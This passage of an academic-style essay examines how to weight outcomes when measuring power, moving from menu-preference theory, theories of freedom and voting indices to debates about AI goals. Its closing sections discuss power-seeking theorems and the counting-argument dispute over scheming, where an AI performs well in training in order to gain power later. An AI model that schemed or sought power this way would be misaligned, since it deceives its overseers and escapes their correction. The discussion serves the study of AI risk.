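Lotteries still don't separate a taste's weight from its scale. Suppose we double the weight of Dana's steak taste from 3 to 6 but halve the value of steak under it from 1 to 0.5. Steak still contributes 3 points to any menu that includes it, so every total in the table and every comparison involving lotteries stays the same.

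| Weight of steak taste | Value of steak under it | Contribution to the total | Chance of wanting steak, if weights are probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 75% |

Ahn and Sarver set out exactly which changes to the weights and utilities leave the ranking of menus the same. For each taste separately, you can multiply the utilities by any positive number if you divide the weight by the same number. You can also add any constant to a taste's utilities, and rescale all the weights together so that they sum to 1. You therefore can't tell from a ranking of menus, however detailed, whether a taste matters because it is likely or because a lot is at stake when it occurs.

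This matters to anyone who wants to defend a ranking of positions rather than just produce one. If a judge calls a position powerful because most people want what it offers, we can't tell from the ranking alone whether the judge relied on how many people want it or on a view about how much it matters.

Dekel and colleagues suggest measuring tastes against something whose value never changes, such as money. Suppose that when Dana wants steak, it is worth either £10 or £20 more to her than the other dishes, but we don't know which. Adding steak at a £15 surcharge improves a salad menu only if steak is worth £20 more, so her ranking of menus with prices would reveal the scale. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) recovers beliefs another way, by letting choices between menus depend on objective states of the world.

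The money method works for Dana if she values money equally whatever she feels like eating. It is harder to apply to goals in general, because hardly anything has the same value under every possible goal.

### Adding later choices

Ahn and Sarver recover the weights by looking at what people choose once they have the menu. How often Dana picks each dish reveals how likely each taste is, but not how much she cares. Her ranking of menus reveals likelihood multiplied by intensity. Putting the two together separates them, provided that her ranking fits a weighted sum over finitely many tastes, her later choices fit a model of random tastes, and the two agree in these ways:

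- If adding an item strictly improves a menu, she sometimes chooses that item.
- If she sometimes chooses an item, and not just to break a tie, then adding it strictly improves the menu. To rule out ties, she must still sometimes choose the item after any sufficiently small change to it and to the rest of the menu.

They prove that both conditions hold exactly when one list of tastes, with one set of probabilities and utilities, explains both her ranking and her choices. The probabilities are then unique, and the utilities are unique up to a unit shared by all the tastes and a constant for each taste.

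If Dana orders steak on 60% of the evenings when all three dishes are available, the three tastes are equally intense. If she orders it on only a third of those evenings, and the other two tastes are equally common, her taste for steak is three times as intense as each of the others.

If only the first condition holds, then on the night Dana has tastes that she overlooked when booking. If only the second holds, she values options she never uses. Ahn and Sarver read this as a possible sign that she wants freedom of choice for its own sake.

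The counterpart for general power would be to combine someone's ranking of positions with a record of what people in those positions do. Suppose a council ranks a bus pass to the hospital above a bus pass to the cinema. People whose passes cover both make 10% of their trips to the hospital and 90% to the cinema. If the council's ranking is a weighted sum over these two goals, it must count a wanted hospital trip as more than nine times as important as a wanted cinema trip. The council would have to defend that weighting, since the records don't show whether it is right.

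Dana's case is different, though, because her ranking and her choices both come from her, so each can be checked against the other. The council's ranking and the passengers' trips come from different people, so a mismatch between them need not be anyone's mistake. The first condition is also questionable for power. Under it, an option that no current holder uses, such as the right to stand for parliament in a town where nobody wants to, would count for nothing, even though general power is supposed to also cover goals that no current holder has.

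### When a smaller menu is better

Preference for flexibility isn't universal. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who plans in the morning to eat a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger by midday. This person may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. In their model, a menu is worth

U(M) = max [u(o) + v(o)] − max v(o),

where u is how good an item seems in advance, v is how tempting it is, and each maximum is over items in M. Suppose u is 5 for the vegetarian dish and 2 for the hamburger, while v is 0 and 2. The vegetarian dish alone is worth 5 and the hamburger alone is worth 2. A menu with both is worth 5 − 2 = 3, because the person still chooses the vegetarian dish but has to resist the hamburger. If the hamburger's v were 4, the person would give in, and having both would be worth only 2.

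This formula is also a weighted sum over tastes, but the temptation taste has a negative weight. *Closure operators* (2022) proves that if negative weights are allowed, every complete and transitive ranking of the menus from a finite list can be represented by such a sum, with at most 14 tastes when there are three items. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, also obtains a sum over tastes while relaxing both the flexibility and the redundancy conditions. Finding such weights therefore reveals very little about a ranking unless something else restricts them.

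People can have reasons to prefer a smaller menu even without temptation. Dekel and colleagues mention that large menus may be hard to analyse. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models another reason, that a choice might look bad afterwards. It lowers a menu's value by K times the gap between what the person can expect to achieve and what someone with full knowledge would achieve. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, there is no forecast, and an umbrella is worth 1 in rain and nothing in sun, while sunscreen is the reverse. Having only the umbrella is worth 0.5, with no gap. With both on the menu, the person can still expect only 0.5, but full knowledge would bring 1. At K = 0.2, the larger menu is worth 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4.

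### Is power a ranking of this kind?

These examples are about what people prefer, and people can prefer to have less power. The person who avoids the hamburger restaurant may agree that it offers more options. Someone could therefore accept the flexibility condition for power but reject it for preference.

We can also describe temptation in a way that keeps the condition. A position consists of what its holder can bring about. If someone always gives in to hamburgers, a menu with both dishes gives them only the hamburger, so it is no larger than a menu with the hamburger alone. If they can resist, the outcome is a vegetarian lunch after a struggle, which isn't the same as a vegetarian lunch in peace. Neither the menu with both dishes nor the vegetarian menu then contains the other's outcomes. This seems a reasonable way to apply the idea of power, but it relies on a finer description of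 outcomes, and finer descriptions can change a ranking.

The other conditions are harder to carry over to power. Dekel and colleagues defend independence by arguing that a rational person would accept it when planning for their own future choices. It assumes that the person doesn't mind whether a coin toss happens before or after the choice. Someone comparing how powerful two other people are isn't planning their own choices, and may want to give extra credit for certainty, as Heitzig and Potham do. So the theorems show what follows if a ranking of power meets the conditions, but a separate argument about power is needed to show that it should meet them.

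Completeness is the most doubtful condition. A person may have no view about whether a judge is more powerful than a newspaper editor, and the meaning of "power" doesn't obviously require them to have one.

### If some menus stay unranked

Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, shows how the same tastes can produce a partial ranking of items and a complete ranking of menus. One item ranks at least as high as another in the partial ranking only if every taste agrees. Under Dana's three tastes, salad is always at least as good as soup, but steak and salad stay unranked. Under Koida's main condition, adding an item improves a menu exactly when the menu does not already offer an item or lottery that is at least as good by every taste. Soup therefore adds nothing to a menu that already includes salad.

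The partial ranking of dishes is a form of dominance, limited to the tastes on the list, and it needs no weights. Dana's complete ranking puts steak above salad only because the steak taste outweighs the other two together. So some comparisons follow from her list of tastes alone, and the rest depend on the weights.

An incomplete ranking of menus can also be based on weights. It uses a set of weightings instead of a single one, and one menu ranks above another only if it does so under every weighting in the set. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) study a rule of this kind for a group whose members make different predictions, both about the state of the world and about what they will learn before choosing. They also study a rule under which a single favourable prediction is enough to justify a choice.

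In the example with three positions, suppose a judge accepts any weight between 0.3 and 0.45 for the z-goal. A ranks above B because all of these weights are below one half. If the judge accepts any weight from 0.3 to 0.6, A and B stay unranked. If the judge accepts every possible weight, one position ranks above another only when it dominates it.

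## How have political philosophers weighed the outcomes a person can bring about?

Political philosophers have mostly argued about which outcomes ought to count for more. They need an answer to compare two people who can each do things the other can't. Kreps and the economists who followed him instead worked out what weights lie behind a ranking, without asking whether those weights were good.

### Dahl's comparison problem

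In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl treats power as a relation between people. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. He measures this as a change in probability. If a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once Dahl threatens to fail him, Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98.

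Comparing power by the change in probability of a response works well when two people are trying to get the same response from the same person. But in one of Dahl's examples, he can get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. Dahl thinks we can't say whether he or the police have more power until somebody decides to treat the two relationships as comparable. He knows of no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale.

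The kind of response is the hardest of these to compare. Dahl imagines that he can get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. On a strict rule, Dahl has more power only if he can get everything the neighbour can and something more. This is dominance again, and it leaves the two fathers unranked. A looser rule counts responses, which gives Dahl more power by two to one, though many parents would prefer the neighbour's. Dahl concludes that the aims of a particular piece of research have to determine the rule, because the meaning of "power" doesn't settle it.

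His own data show how much this can matter. With two colleagues, he ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions followed their votes between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for taxes and the economy. Pat McCarran came last on foreign policy but seventh on taxes, while Theodore Green was near the top on foreign policy and near the bottom on taxes. Only three senators were in the top third of both lists. A historian of the Cold War and a historian of taxation could both be right to rank McCarran and Green in opposite orders.

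### Importance to whom?

Alvin Goldman, in *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), starts from the idea that power is getting what you want. Roughly, you have power over an issue if it would turn out whichever way you wanted it to. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, builds on the same idea. He asks whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it, whether or not the agent actually does. For example, John Stuart Mill had the control over his wife that Victorian law gave him, even though he deplored it.

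A test like this produces a list of outcomes for each person but doesn't compare the lists, because it treats every outcome the same way.

Goldman adds cost and importance to make comparisons possible, both in this paper and in a 1974 paper on measurement. Because of cost, a guard who can open a gate by pressing a button has more power over it than a visitor who would have to spend a year's wages on a bribe. Goldman explains importance largely by how much an issue affects people's welfare. Someone who controls whether a country goes to war is more powerful than someone who controls the colour of its postboxes, because going to war affects people's welfare more.

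The people whose welfare counts here are mainly those affected, and they can judge the power of a position very differently from the person who holds it. Suppose an engineer can cut off a town's water but can afford very little, while a retired singer can live wherever she likes but affects hardly anyone. If we weight outcomes by the holder's own goals, the singer probably has more power, since the engineer has no use for a town without water, but the engineer has more if we weight them by the townspeople's goals.

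Peter Morriss, whose book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* came out in 1987, defines power as the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they involve other people. He lets importance in through the purpose of the question. As Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (second edition, 2005), reports, Morriss distinguishes three settings in which people talk about power:

- **Practical.** People need to know what others could do for them or to them. Brian Barry's version is that a society's powerful people must include those the CIA would want to bribe.
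- **Moral.** Someone accused of causing harm, or of failing to prevent it, can often escape blame by showing that they lacked the power to do otherwise.
- **Evaluative.** People judge societies by how far citizens can meet their own needs, and by how far they are free from the power of others.

Each setting suggests different weights. A spy agency weights outcomes by its own interests, and someone assigning blame weights them by the harm done. Morriss sees no conflict between a utilitarian who is pleased that people have so much power to satisfy their wants and a romantic who regrets how little power they have to develop themselves, because the two are measuring different things.

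Lukes thinks some of these disputes involve more than a difference of purpose. He defines power in social life as the ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering one's own interests or affecting those of others, for better or worse. People who agree on all the facts may then disagree about who is powerful because their moral and political views differ. For example, many people on ordinary incomes can't find decent housing in large cities. Lukes counts politicians as powerful to the extent that they could fix this problem and don't. Someone who thought the government should stay out of housing might not consider politicians at all.

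Morriss's approach is right for the spy and the moralist, who want different information. It is less convincing when two people both want to know which of two societies gives its citizens more power over their own lives. They can still weight the outcomes differently, because a shared purpose narrows the range of reasonable weights but seldom leaves only one set.

### Traffic lights and worship

The best-known argument for weighting by importance is about freedom. In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), the philosopher Charles Taylor considers theories that define freedom as the absence of interference by other people. He compares Britain with Albania, which had far fewer traffic lights but whose communist government had banned religion. Most Londoners met a red light several times a day, whereas even devout people attended public worship much less often. If we only count the acts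 that each country prevented, Albania might be the freer one.

Taylor thinks nobody could accept a measure of freedom that ignores how significant the restricted actions are. He considers a new traffic light a trivial restriction and a ban on worship a serious one, because religion is central to many people's lives and crossing a junction without stopping is not. He concludes that we can't say how free people are without judging which of their purposes are significant.

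He also denies that people are always the final authority on what matters to them. Someone may be wrong about this when they give up a career they value because of an irrational fear of public speaking, or ruin a friendship out of spite. So the weights depend on a person's real purposes, which someone else may sometimes judge better. This makes the measure less dependent on passing moods, but it also allows a government to claim that it knows its citizens' real purposes better than they do.

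Ian Carter replies in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that a proper count doesn't favour Albania. A traffic light mostly just affects the time at which drivers can cross a junction. A ban on religion rules out a great many activities, including meeting, teaching, building and publishing, and a government has to restrict many more to enforce it. Carter also counts combinations of actions instead of single ones. If somebody can attend a service or stay at home, and can keep £50 or give it away, they have four combinations available. If attending always brings a £50 fine, each single action is still possible, but they can't both attend and keep the money, so only three combinations remain. Carter then adjusts the count for how likely it is that somebody will prevent each combination.

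He measures actions by their extent in space and time, so that the result doesn't depend on how people divide them up. This deals with the problem of the Greek islands, since drawing more boundaries on a map doesn't make Greece any larger.

Carter's deeper objection is that Taylor's weights make freedom itself redundant. If freedom to worship counts for a lot only because worship matters, and freedom to publish only because publishing matters, then a call for "more freedom" is just a call for those particular things. Carter thinks freedom is also valuable whatever it allows people to do, partly because people are fallible and don't know what they will turn out to want. The same worry applies to general power, because a measure that gives nearly all the weight to a few important outcomes isn't very general.

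But measuring physical extent also relies on a weighting, as measuring the volume of a set of options does. A permit to roam 1,000 square kilometres of desert covers a hundred times the area of a permit to move around a city of 10 square kilometres, though almost nobody wants to visit places in proportion to their area. Marking a ballot paper is a tiny movement, and one vote hardly ever changes what happens next, so the measure counts the right to vote as very little freedom. Carter could say that denying someone the vote is a serious wrong for reasons other than how much freedom it removes. That is a good reply, but then the measure leaves out something many people mean when they call the disenfranchised powerless.

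Matthew Kramer takes a middle position in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003). Like Carter, he counts combinations of actions and agrees that people can be free to do worthless things. But he thinks a measure of overall freedom should give extra weight to more significant options. Suppose one country's traffic rules remove 5% of the combinations open to a citizen, and another country's ban on worship removes 2%. On a purely physical measure, the traffic rules reduce freedom more. If combinations involving worship count three times as much, the ban reduces it more, by 6 to 5. Kramer and Carter therefore disagree about whether such extra weight is justified.

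### Goods that everyone wants

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls looked for a way to tell who is worse off without ranking people's ends or ways of life. He proposed comparing their shares of primary goods, which are means he thought every rational person wants more of. They include rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. If he is right, someone with more of every primary good is better placed whatever their goals, at least among people with reasonable plans of life.

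In 1973, Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz objected that the list of primary goods isn't neutral between ways of life. Nagel argued that these goods are very useful to someone with an individual plan that needs money and legal protection, but much less useful to someone whose idea of a good life requires a particular kind of community, where everyone works towards shared ideals. Schwartz gave the example of a socialist who believes that people fulfil themselves through their work, and who thinks that having more than a modest amount of wealth would harm them.

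Rawls could reply that nobody has to keep wealth they don't want. This helps when the concern is a person's own wealth, but Schwartz's socialist and Nagel's believer in a shared way of life can't give away the effects of living among people who are all pursuing wealth.

In his main reply, developed from 1975 onwards, he gives up the claim to neutrality. He says that no society has room for every way of life, and that a just one will suit some better than others. He came to define primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, who can form and revise their own plans and cooperate on fair terms. This is a more defensible basis for the list, but it depends on a political ideal of what citizens are, so the goods are no longer simply what anyone would want whatever else they wanted.

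People who accept the list still have to combine the goods on it. Suppose a dentist has 8 points for income and 2 for authority, while a mayor has 4 and 7. If income has a weight of w and authority has a weight of 1 − w, the dentist scores 2 + 6w and the mayor scores 7 − 3w. The dentist is ahead when w is greater than 5/9, and the mayor is ahead when w is less than 5/9.

Rawls reduces this index problem by putting the basic liberties first, so that no amount of money can make up for losing them, and by using the index mainly to identify the worst-off group and compare its prospects. To set the weights, he suggests asking which mix of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer. This bases the weights on the preferences of the people who hold the goods, but it works only if people in the group want roughly the same mix. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1973 that with more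 than one primary good, weighting them is as hard in principle as comparing different people's welfare, a comparison Rawls had hoped to avoid.

A shared index can also conflict with what individuals want. With equal weights, the dentist scores 5 and the mayor 5.5, so someone who would much rather be a dentist counts as better off after becoming mayor. The same would be true of a whole town of people with that preference. Allan Gibbard showed in 1979 that Rawls's principle can therefore require arrangements that everyone affected likes less than some alternative.

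Amartya Sen also pointed out that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A wheelchair user and a runner with equal incomes can't reach the same places. Anyone using primary goods to measure power therefore still has to work out which outcomes the goods make possible and then weight those outcomes.

### Voting as a test case

Voting is simpler to study because each voter wants one of two results and the rules determine the outcome of every combination of votes. Lionel Penrose proposed a measure of voting power in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented a version of it in 1965. The measure is the probability that a voter is decisive, meaning that the result would change if that voter switched sides. The calculation treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, as though everyone voted by tossing a fair coin.

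Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, illustrate it with the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. In 1958 a proposal needed 12 of the Council's 17 votes. Six members make 64 possible combinations:

| Member | Votes | Combinations in which it is on the winning side | Combinations in which it is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany or Italy | 4 | 42 | 20 |
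| Belgium or the Netherlands | 2 | 38 | 12 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 32 | 0 |

Luxembourg had a vote that could never change the result. The other members' votes always added up to an even number, so a proposal could never be one vote short. Luxembourg was still on the winning side half the time, by luck. *Power and Luck* quotes Barry's definition of power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires, and by that definition Luxembourg had none. Dahl's ranking of senators also has trouble distinguishing power from being on the winning side, because a senator who always guessed which side would win and joined it would look extremely influential.

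This measure hardly depends on the holder's goals, because it applies both to a voter who wants a proposal to pass and to one who wants it to fail. It depends on the weights given to the ways the other voters might vote, and changing those weights can reverse a ranking. If France, Germany and the Netherlands favour a proposal, Italy opposes it, and Belgium is equally likely to vote either way, then Belgium is always decisive, while France is decisive only when Belgium votes yes. Luxembourg's score is zero under any weighting.

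The measure also counts every decision equally, so a vote on fishing quotas matters as much as one on the Union's budget. How power is measured depends, too, on what people think voting is for. Some measures, such as the Shapley–Shubik index, treat voting as a contest for a fixed prize that the winners share. Felsenthal and Machover compare two rules for a committee of three. Under majority rule each member is decisive half the time, and under unanimity a quarter of the time. But if power is an expected share of a prize, each member has a third under both rules.

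### Do people vote like coins?

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption that every combination of votes is equally likely. It has a consequence that anyone can check. If n people toss coins, the proportion of heads gets closer to a half as n grows, so large elections should be much closer than small ones in percentage terms. The probability that one vote is decisive is then about

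√(2/(πn)),

which is 1 in 125 for 10,000 voters and 1 in 1,250 for a million. A state with a hundred times as many voters gives each of them a tenth of the chance to decide its result. If that state also has a hundred times as many votes in a national body, it is about a hundred times as likely to be decisive there. Each of its voters then has ten times as much power overall. Penrose therefore recommended weights based on square roots, so that a nation of 400 million would get ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million.

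The argument fails if large elections are no closer than small ones. A voter's chance of deciding a state's result is then inversely proportional to the number of voters, n. This cancels out a larger state's extra votes, so it is fair to give each state votes in proportion to its population.

Gelman and colleagues fitted a curve in which the margin of victory, as a share of the vote, is proportional to a power of n, the number of voters. The exponent would be −0.5 if every vote were a coin toss and 0 if the margin were unrelated to the number of voters. For presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000, the best fit was −0.16. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so the coin-toss model predicts that its typical margin should be less than a sixth of Vermont's, while the fitted curve puts it at a little over half.

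They repeated the test on elections to both chambers of US state legislatures, the US House (from 1896 onward) and the US Senate, and on national elections in Europe. In every case the fitted exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. They also used forecasts to estimate the probability that a single vote would decide a presidential election, and found that this probability varied little with the size of the voter's state.

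In a simulation, the researchers took presidential votes by congressional district, removed each year's national swing, and shuffled the districts at random among the states. The fitted exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly the value expected from coin-tossing. This suggests that real elections differ from coin-tossing because voters move together, as when a recession or a scandal affects a whole region or country.

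This is strong evidence against using the square-root rule to describe real elections, but the index may still be useful elsewhere. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people bargained over blocks of votes in supervised online chat rooms, designed to keep out other political forces. Two standard indices matched the power that the blocks gave their holders, while simple proportionality did not. The indices do better when researchers remove the things that make real voters differ from the model.

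### Power under the rules alone

Felsenthal and Machover had already defended the index against the charge that it ignores how people really vote. They accept that it does, but its purpose is to measure the part of a voter's power that comes from the constitution. They compare this to equality before the law. In 1995, the four largest EU members had ten votes each. The designers could make them equal under the rules, but equal votes didn't give them equal influence, which also depends on diplomacy and on who agrees with whom. A constitution also has to last through decades of changing preferences.

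This is a good reason to ignore which party a particular region currently votes for. Gelman and colleagues agree that nobody should get extra votes for living in a state where one party always wins. But they argue that a general rule should fit the general pattern, and in all their data voters move together. Another defender of the index, Dennis Leech, justifies counting every combination equally by saying that each voter has the right to choose freely. Gelman and colleagues answer that this confuses treating voters equally with treating combinations equally, since a model can treat all voters alike and still make neighbours likely to agree.

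Felsenthal and Machover also rely on the principle of indifference, which they consider safe when there are finitely many clearly distinct cases. Even then, it can be applied in more than one way. Suppose a fifth voter breaks ties among four others. The four can vote in 16 combinations, six of which are ties, so if all combinations are equally likely, the fifth voter is decisive 37.5% of the time. If instead the five possible totals of yes votes, from zero to four, are equally likely, a tie happens only 20% of the time. With many voters, the second method makes the chance of a tie fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters, much as it does in the election data.

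Making every combination of votes equally likely assumes that votes are independent. After 99 people in a row had voted yes, an observer would still have to give the next person an even chance of voting no. Someone who knew nothing about the voters at the start would have no reason to accept that. A defender could correctly say that only the combinations are basic cases, since with four voters a total of two yes votes covers six of them, but that doesn't justify assuming independence.

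Ignoring preferences creates another problem when measuring citizens' power. Ingham and Kolodny point out that an index that does so can't distinguish members of a permanent minority, who lose vote after vote, from anyone else. A minority asking whether it has any real say therefore has reason to include preferences, even though a committee designing a constitution has reason to leave them out. Napel and Widgrén, in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reject the view that statements about decision-making power have to rely on preference-free indices.

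### What weighting by importance achieves

Weighting outcomes by importance can settle comparisons that dominance leaves open. Anyone who thinks that wars and taxes matter more than an evening at the prison chess club will call the president more powerful than the prisoner, whatever exact weights they use. In closer cases, such as the engineer and the singer, the answer depends on whose view of importance we use.

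Even if there is a true account of what matters, it may not single out one weighting, because "importance" can mean at least two things. Taylor weights an option by how much it contributes to purposes worth having. Goldman and Lukes look at how much difference an outcome makes to people, for better or worse. The ability to start a nuclear war contributes to hardly any purpose worth having, so it adds almost nothing to a person's power on Taylor's kind of weighting. On Goldman and Lukes's kind, it may add more than everything else that person can do.

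## Can the weighting be read as an observer's uncertainty about an AI's goals?

An observer trying to predict what an AI will do needs to know which goals it is likely to have, not which outcomes are important. Another way to set the weights, then, is for the observer to weight each goal by how likely they think the AI is to have it. No single weighting has to be right for everyone in that case, because people with different evidence should have different expectations.

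The main writers on AI goals often describe their weightings as an observer's uncertainty. Turner and colleagues suggest that the distribution D could represent "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". Engineers may need such a prior when they know where a system will run but not the exact form of its reward, as may someone thinking about future systems that nobody has designed yet. Gallow, who writes about an imagined superintelligent AI called Sia, calls his distribution "our probability distribution over Sia's desires". One of his conditions is that we don't expect her desires to be better satisfied in any one world than in another. Tarsney uses randomly generated goals to represent ignorance of an agent's final goals.

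Thorstad also describes the weights as credences, or degrees of belief, but attributes them to the agents themselves. An agent that is unsure of its own goal is like Dana, who books a restaurant without knowing what she will want to eat. The usual worry about AI is different, because a system may have a settled goal that the people watching it don't know.

Turner and colleagues add that their results don't depend on uncertainty, since they also hold when the reward function is known. Suppose an observer knows that a machine's only goal is to be off. Two of the three goals in that goal's orbit still favour running, so the theorem holds. But the observer should predict that the machine will turn itself off.

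### Belief, frequency and measure

A distribution over goals can describe at least three things:

- **Belief.** How confident a particular person is that an agent has each goal. This changes as the person learns more.
- **Frequency.** How often each goal would turn up among the systems that a training process would produce. This is a fact about the process, whether or not anyone knows it.
- **Measure.** The size of each region in the space of possible goals, such as its volume. This describes neither anyone's opinion nor any actual machine.

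A claim can be true of one weighting and false of another. Suppose a company trains cleaning robots that can do x or y while running, or be off (z). The training process rewards them for finishing and shutting down, and 90% of the resulting robots have being off as their top goal. A visitor knows only that the company uses either this process or an older one, which gives 10% of robots that top goal, and considers the two equally likely.

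| | Share of goals that favour being off | Do most goals favour running? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure (uniform volume) | 1/3 | Yes |
| Frequency (the company's process) | 90% | No |
| Belief (the visitor's) | 50% | Neither side has a majority |

If the visitor then learns that one robot from the process wants to be off, their probability that the next one will too should rise from 50% to 82%, but the frequency and the volume stay the same.

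Someone who knows the frequency and nothing else about a particular robot should adopt the frequency as their belief. They have no similar reason to adopt the volume unless they accept the principle of indifference or make some other assumption about where goals come from.

A weighting of goals can be useful even if it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described attainable utility preservation, a method for stopping an AI from doing accidental damage. The AI has a task, but it loses points for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly generated goals. In one test, this penalty makes it take a slightly longer path instead of pushing a box irreversibly into a corner. Follow-up work in larger environments got good results with only one randomly generated goal. Nobody has to think that the designers' real goal came from the same distribution.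 The method can work because the ability to achieve one goal often goes with the ability to achieve another, as when an agent's destruction removes both.

Frequencies depend on which training runs we count, and even runs of a single procedure can end differently. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one was a "Party loyalist", and another praised its own answers. Zhong calls this a toy project, and training with fixed criteria might give more uniform results. Personas also aren't goals, but if goals vary like this between runs, an observer who knows the training procedure still has only a probability distribution over the AI's goals.

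### Two observers, one agent

If the weights are beliefs, two people can assign different amounts of power to the same agent in the same position. Suppose an AI is in position A, where it can secure x or y. An engineer who has read its training records gives the z-goal a probability of 0.6, and a journalist who has read only the press release gives it 0.3. The AI's power is then 0.4 according to the engineer and 0.7 according to the journalist. They also rank A and B in opposite orders.

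This is fine for a forecast. If the AI gets to choose between A and B, the engineer expects it to choose B and the journalist expects it to choose A. Over many such forecasts, we can check whose probabilities were closer to what happened. But a forecaster doesn't really need a measure of power, because the probability of each choice is enough. That probability doesn't depend on how the utilities of different goals are scaled, whereas an average of those utilities does.

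This reading is less acceptable as an account of what power is. If the journalist reads the training records and comes to agree with the engineer, the AI's power drops from 0.7 to 0.4, although nothing about the AI or its position has changed. It would be more natural to say that the journalist's estimate has changed. The journalist was presumably estimating how well the position serves the AI's actual goal, which is goal-relative power. General power would then be only an estimate of goal-relative power, and an observer who learned the goal would no longer need it.

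A weighting based on beliefs about an agent's goals also leaves out abilities that the agent doesn't want to use. An observer who knew John Stuart Mill's views on marriage would have given almost no weight to his legal control over his wife. An AI that runs a city's water supply has great power over the city, even if everyone is rightly sure that it will never cut the water off. The city has good reason to care about this power, since someone might steal the AI or retrain it.

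One remedy is to specify the evidence, for instance as everything publicly known about the AI. People who reason alike from that evidence would then agree about the AI's power, but somebody still has to choose which evidence to use. Frequencies avoid this dependence on observers, but they have the odd consequence that two robots with the same goal and options could differ in power because they came from different factories.

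Reading the weighting as an observer's belief works well for predicting behaviour. It also avoids a privileged weighting, but it does so by replacing the question of what an agent is able to do with the question of what someone expects it to want.

### Rearranged goals and learned goals

Even when a distribution over goals is used as a forecast, it is only as good as the reasons for its weights. Thorstad's main objection to Turner and colleagues' theorem is that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so learning what it would do if it assigned those values to different outcomes tells us little about what it will do.

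In his example of the old lady, there are 24 ways to rearrange the values of helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. Anyone who considered the 24 equally likely would put the probability of a crime at 75%. That estimate would be absurd if the agent were a person with an ordinary upbringing, because such a person learned their values by learning what these actions are like. Turner and colleagues' model leaves out learning and the environment in which it happens, so it can't show how easily an agent could have ended up with different values.

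Thorstad thinks the same holds for an AI that learns values well, and he argues that language models are less likely than simpler systems to take a badly specified goal literally. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what a model would do when an unwanted action would help it finish a real task.

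The best reply to Thorstad is to drop the claim that all rearrangements are equally likely and consider which goals remain possible after training. Suppose training shows that an AI prefers x to y, but it never has to choose between either of them and z. Three of the six possible orders fit this evidence: x-y-z, x-z-y and z-x-y. The AI would choose A over B under the first two and B over A under the third. An observer who considers the three equally likely would therefore put the probability that it chooses A at two thirds, the same as before training. Krakovna and Kramár have proved a theorem about goals that fit an agent's training in this way.

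Thorstad could answer that the three remaining orders aren't equally likely either. A child who learns not to hit people also learns something about kicking them, and an AI that learned why x is better than y may have learned something that applies to z. The disagreement is then about how far learned values carry over to choices that never came up in training. Counting the remaining orders can't settle that, because the weight each order should get depends on how far those values carry over.

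Tarsney's version of the argument for caution relies on weaker assumptions. He uses random goals to establish a default tendency to seek power, then adds that it is hard to be very confident, before releasing an AI, that training has removed this tendency. A modest chance that training has failed can justify precautions if the result would be a catastrophe. But this doesn't show that most trained systems would seek power, and Tarsney is unsure whether aligning AI agents will be hard.

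### The dispute over counting arguments

A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI performs well in training so that it can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, whose earlier report called power useful "almost by definition", gave a counting argument for expecting scheming. A model that scores well because it wants to do the assigned task must have a fairly specific goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since scoring well would help it achieve that goal. More goals would therefore produce schemers, which seems to make schemers more likely.

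Carlsmith put more trust in a looser version. In this version, scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training avoids it, because there are many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well. He estimated a roughly 25% chance of scheming if developers train advanced, goal-directed AIs with ordinary methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never work on new data. Suppose a network learns to answer ten yes-or-no questions and then faces ten new ones. All 1,024 ways of answering the new questions fit the training perfectly, but only one is entirely correct. Yet networks often do well on new questions, so counting the possibilities equally is a bad guide to what training produces. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming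 arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that they had counted the wrong things. If we count programs or settings of a network's parameters instead of patterns of answers, simple patterns get far more weight, because many more settings produce them. Counting then correctly predicts that networks generalise. This is a fair answer to the parallel, but it makes the argument about scheming harder to complete, because its proponents must now show that more parameter settings lead to scheming, which requires knowing how networks represent goals.

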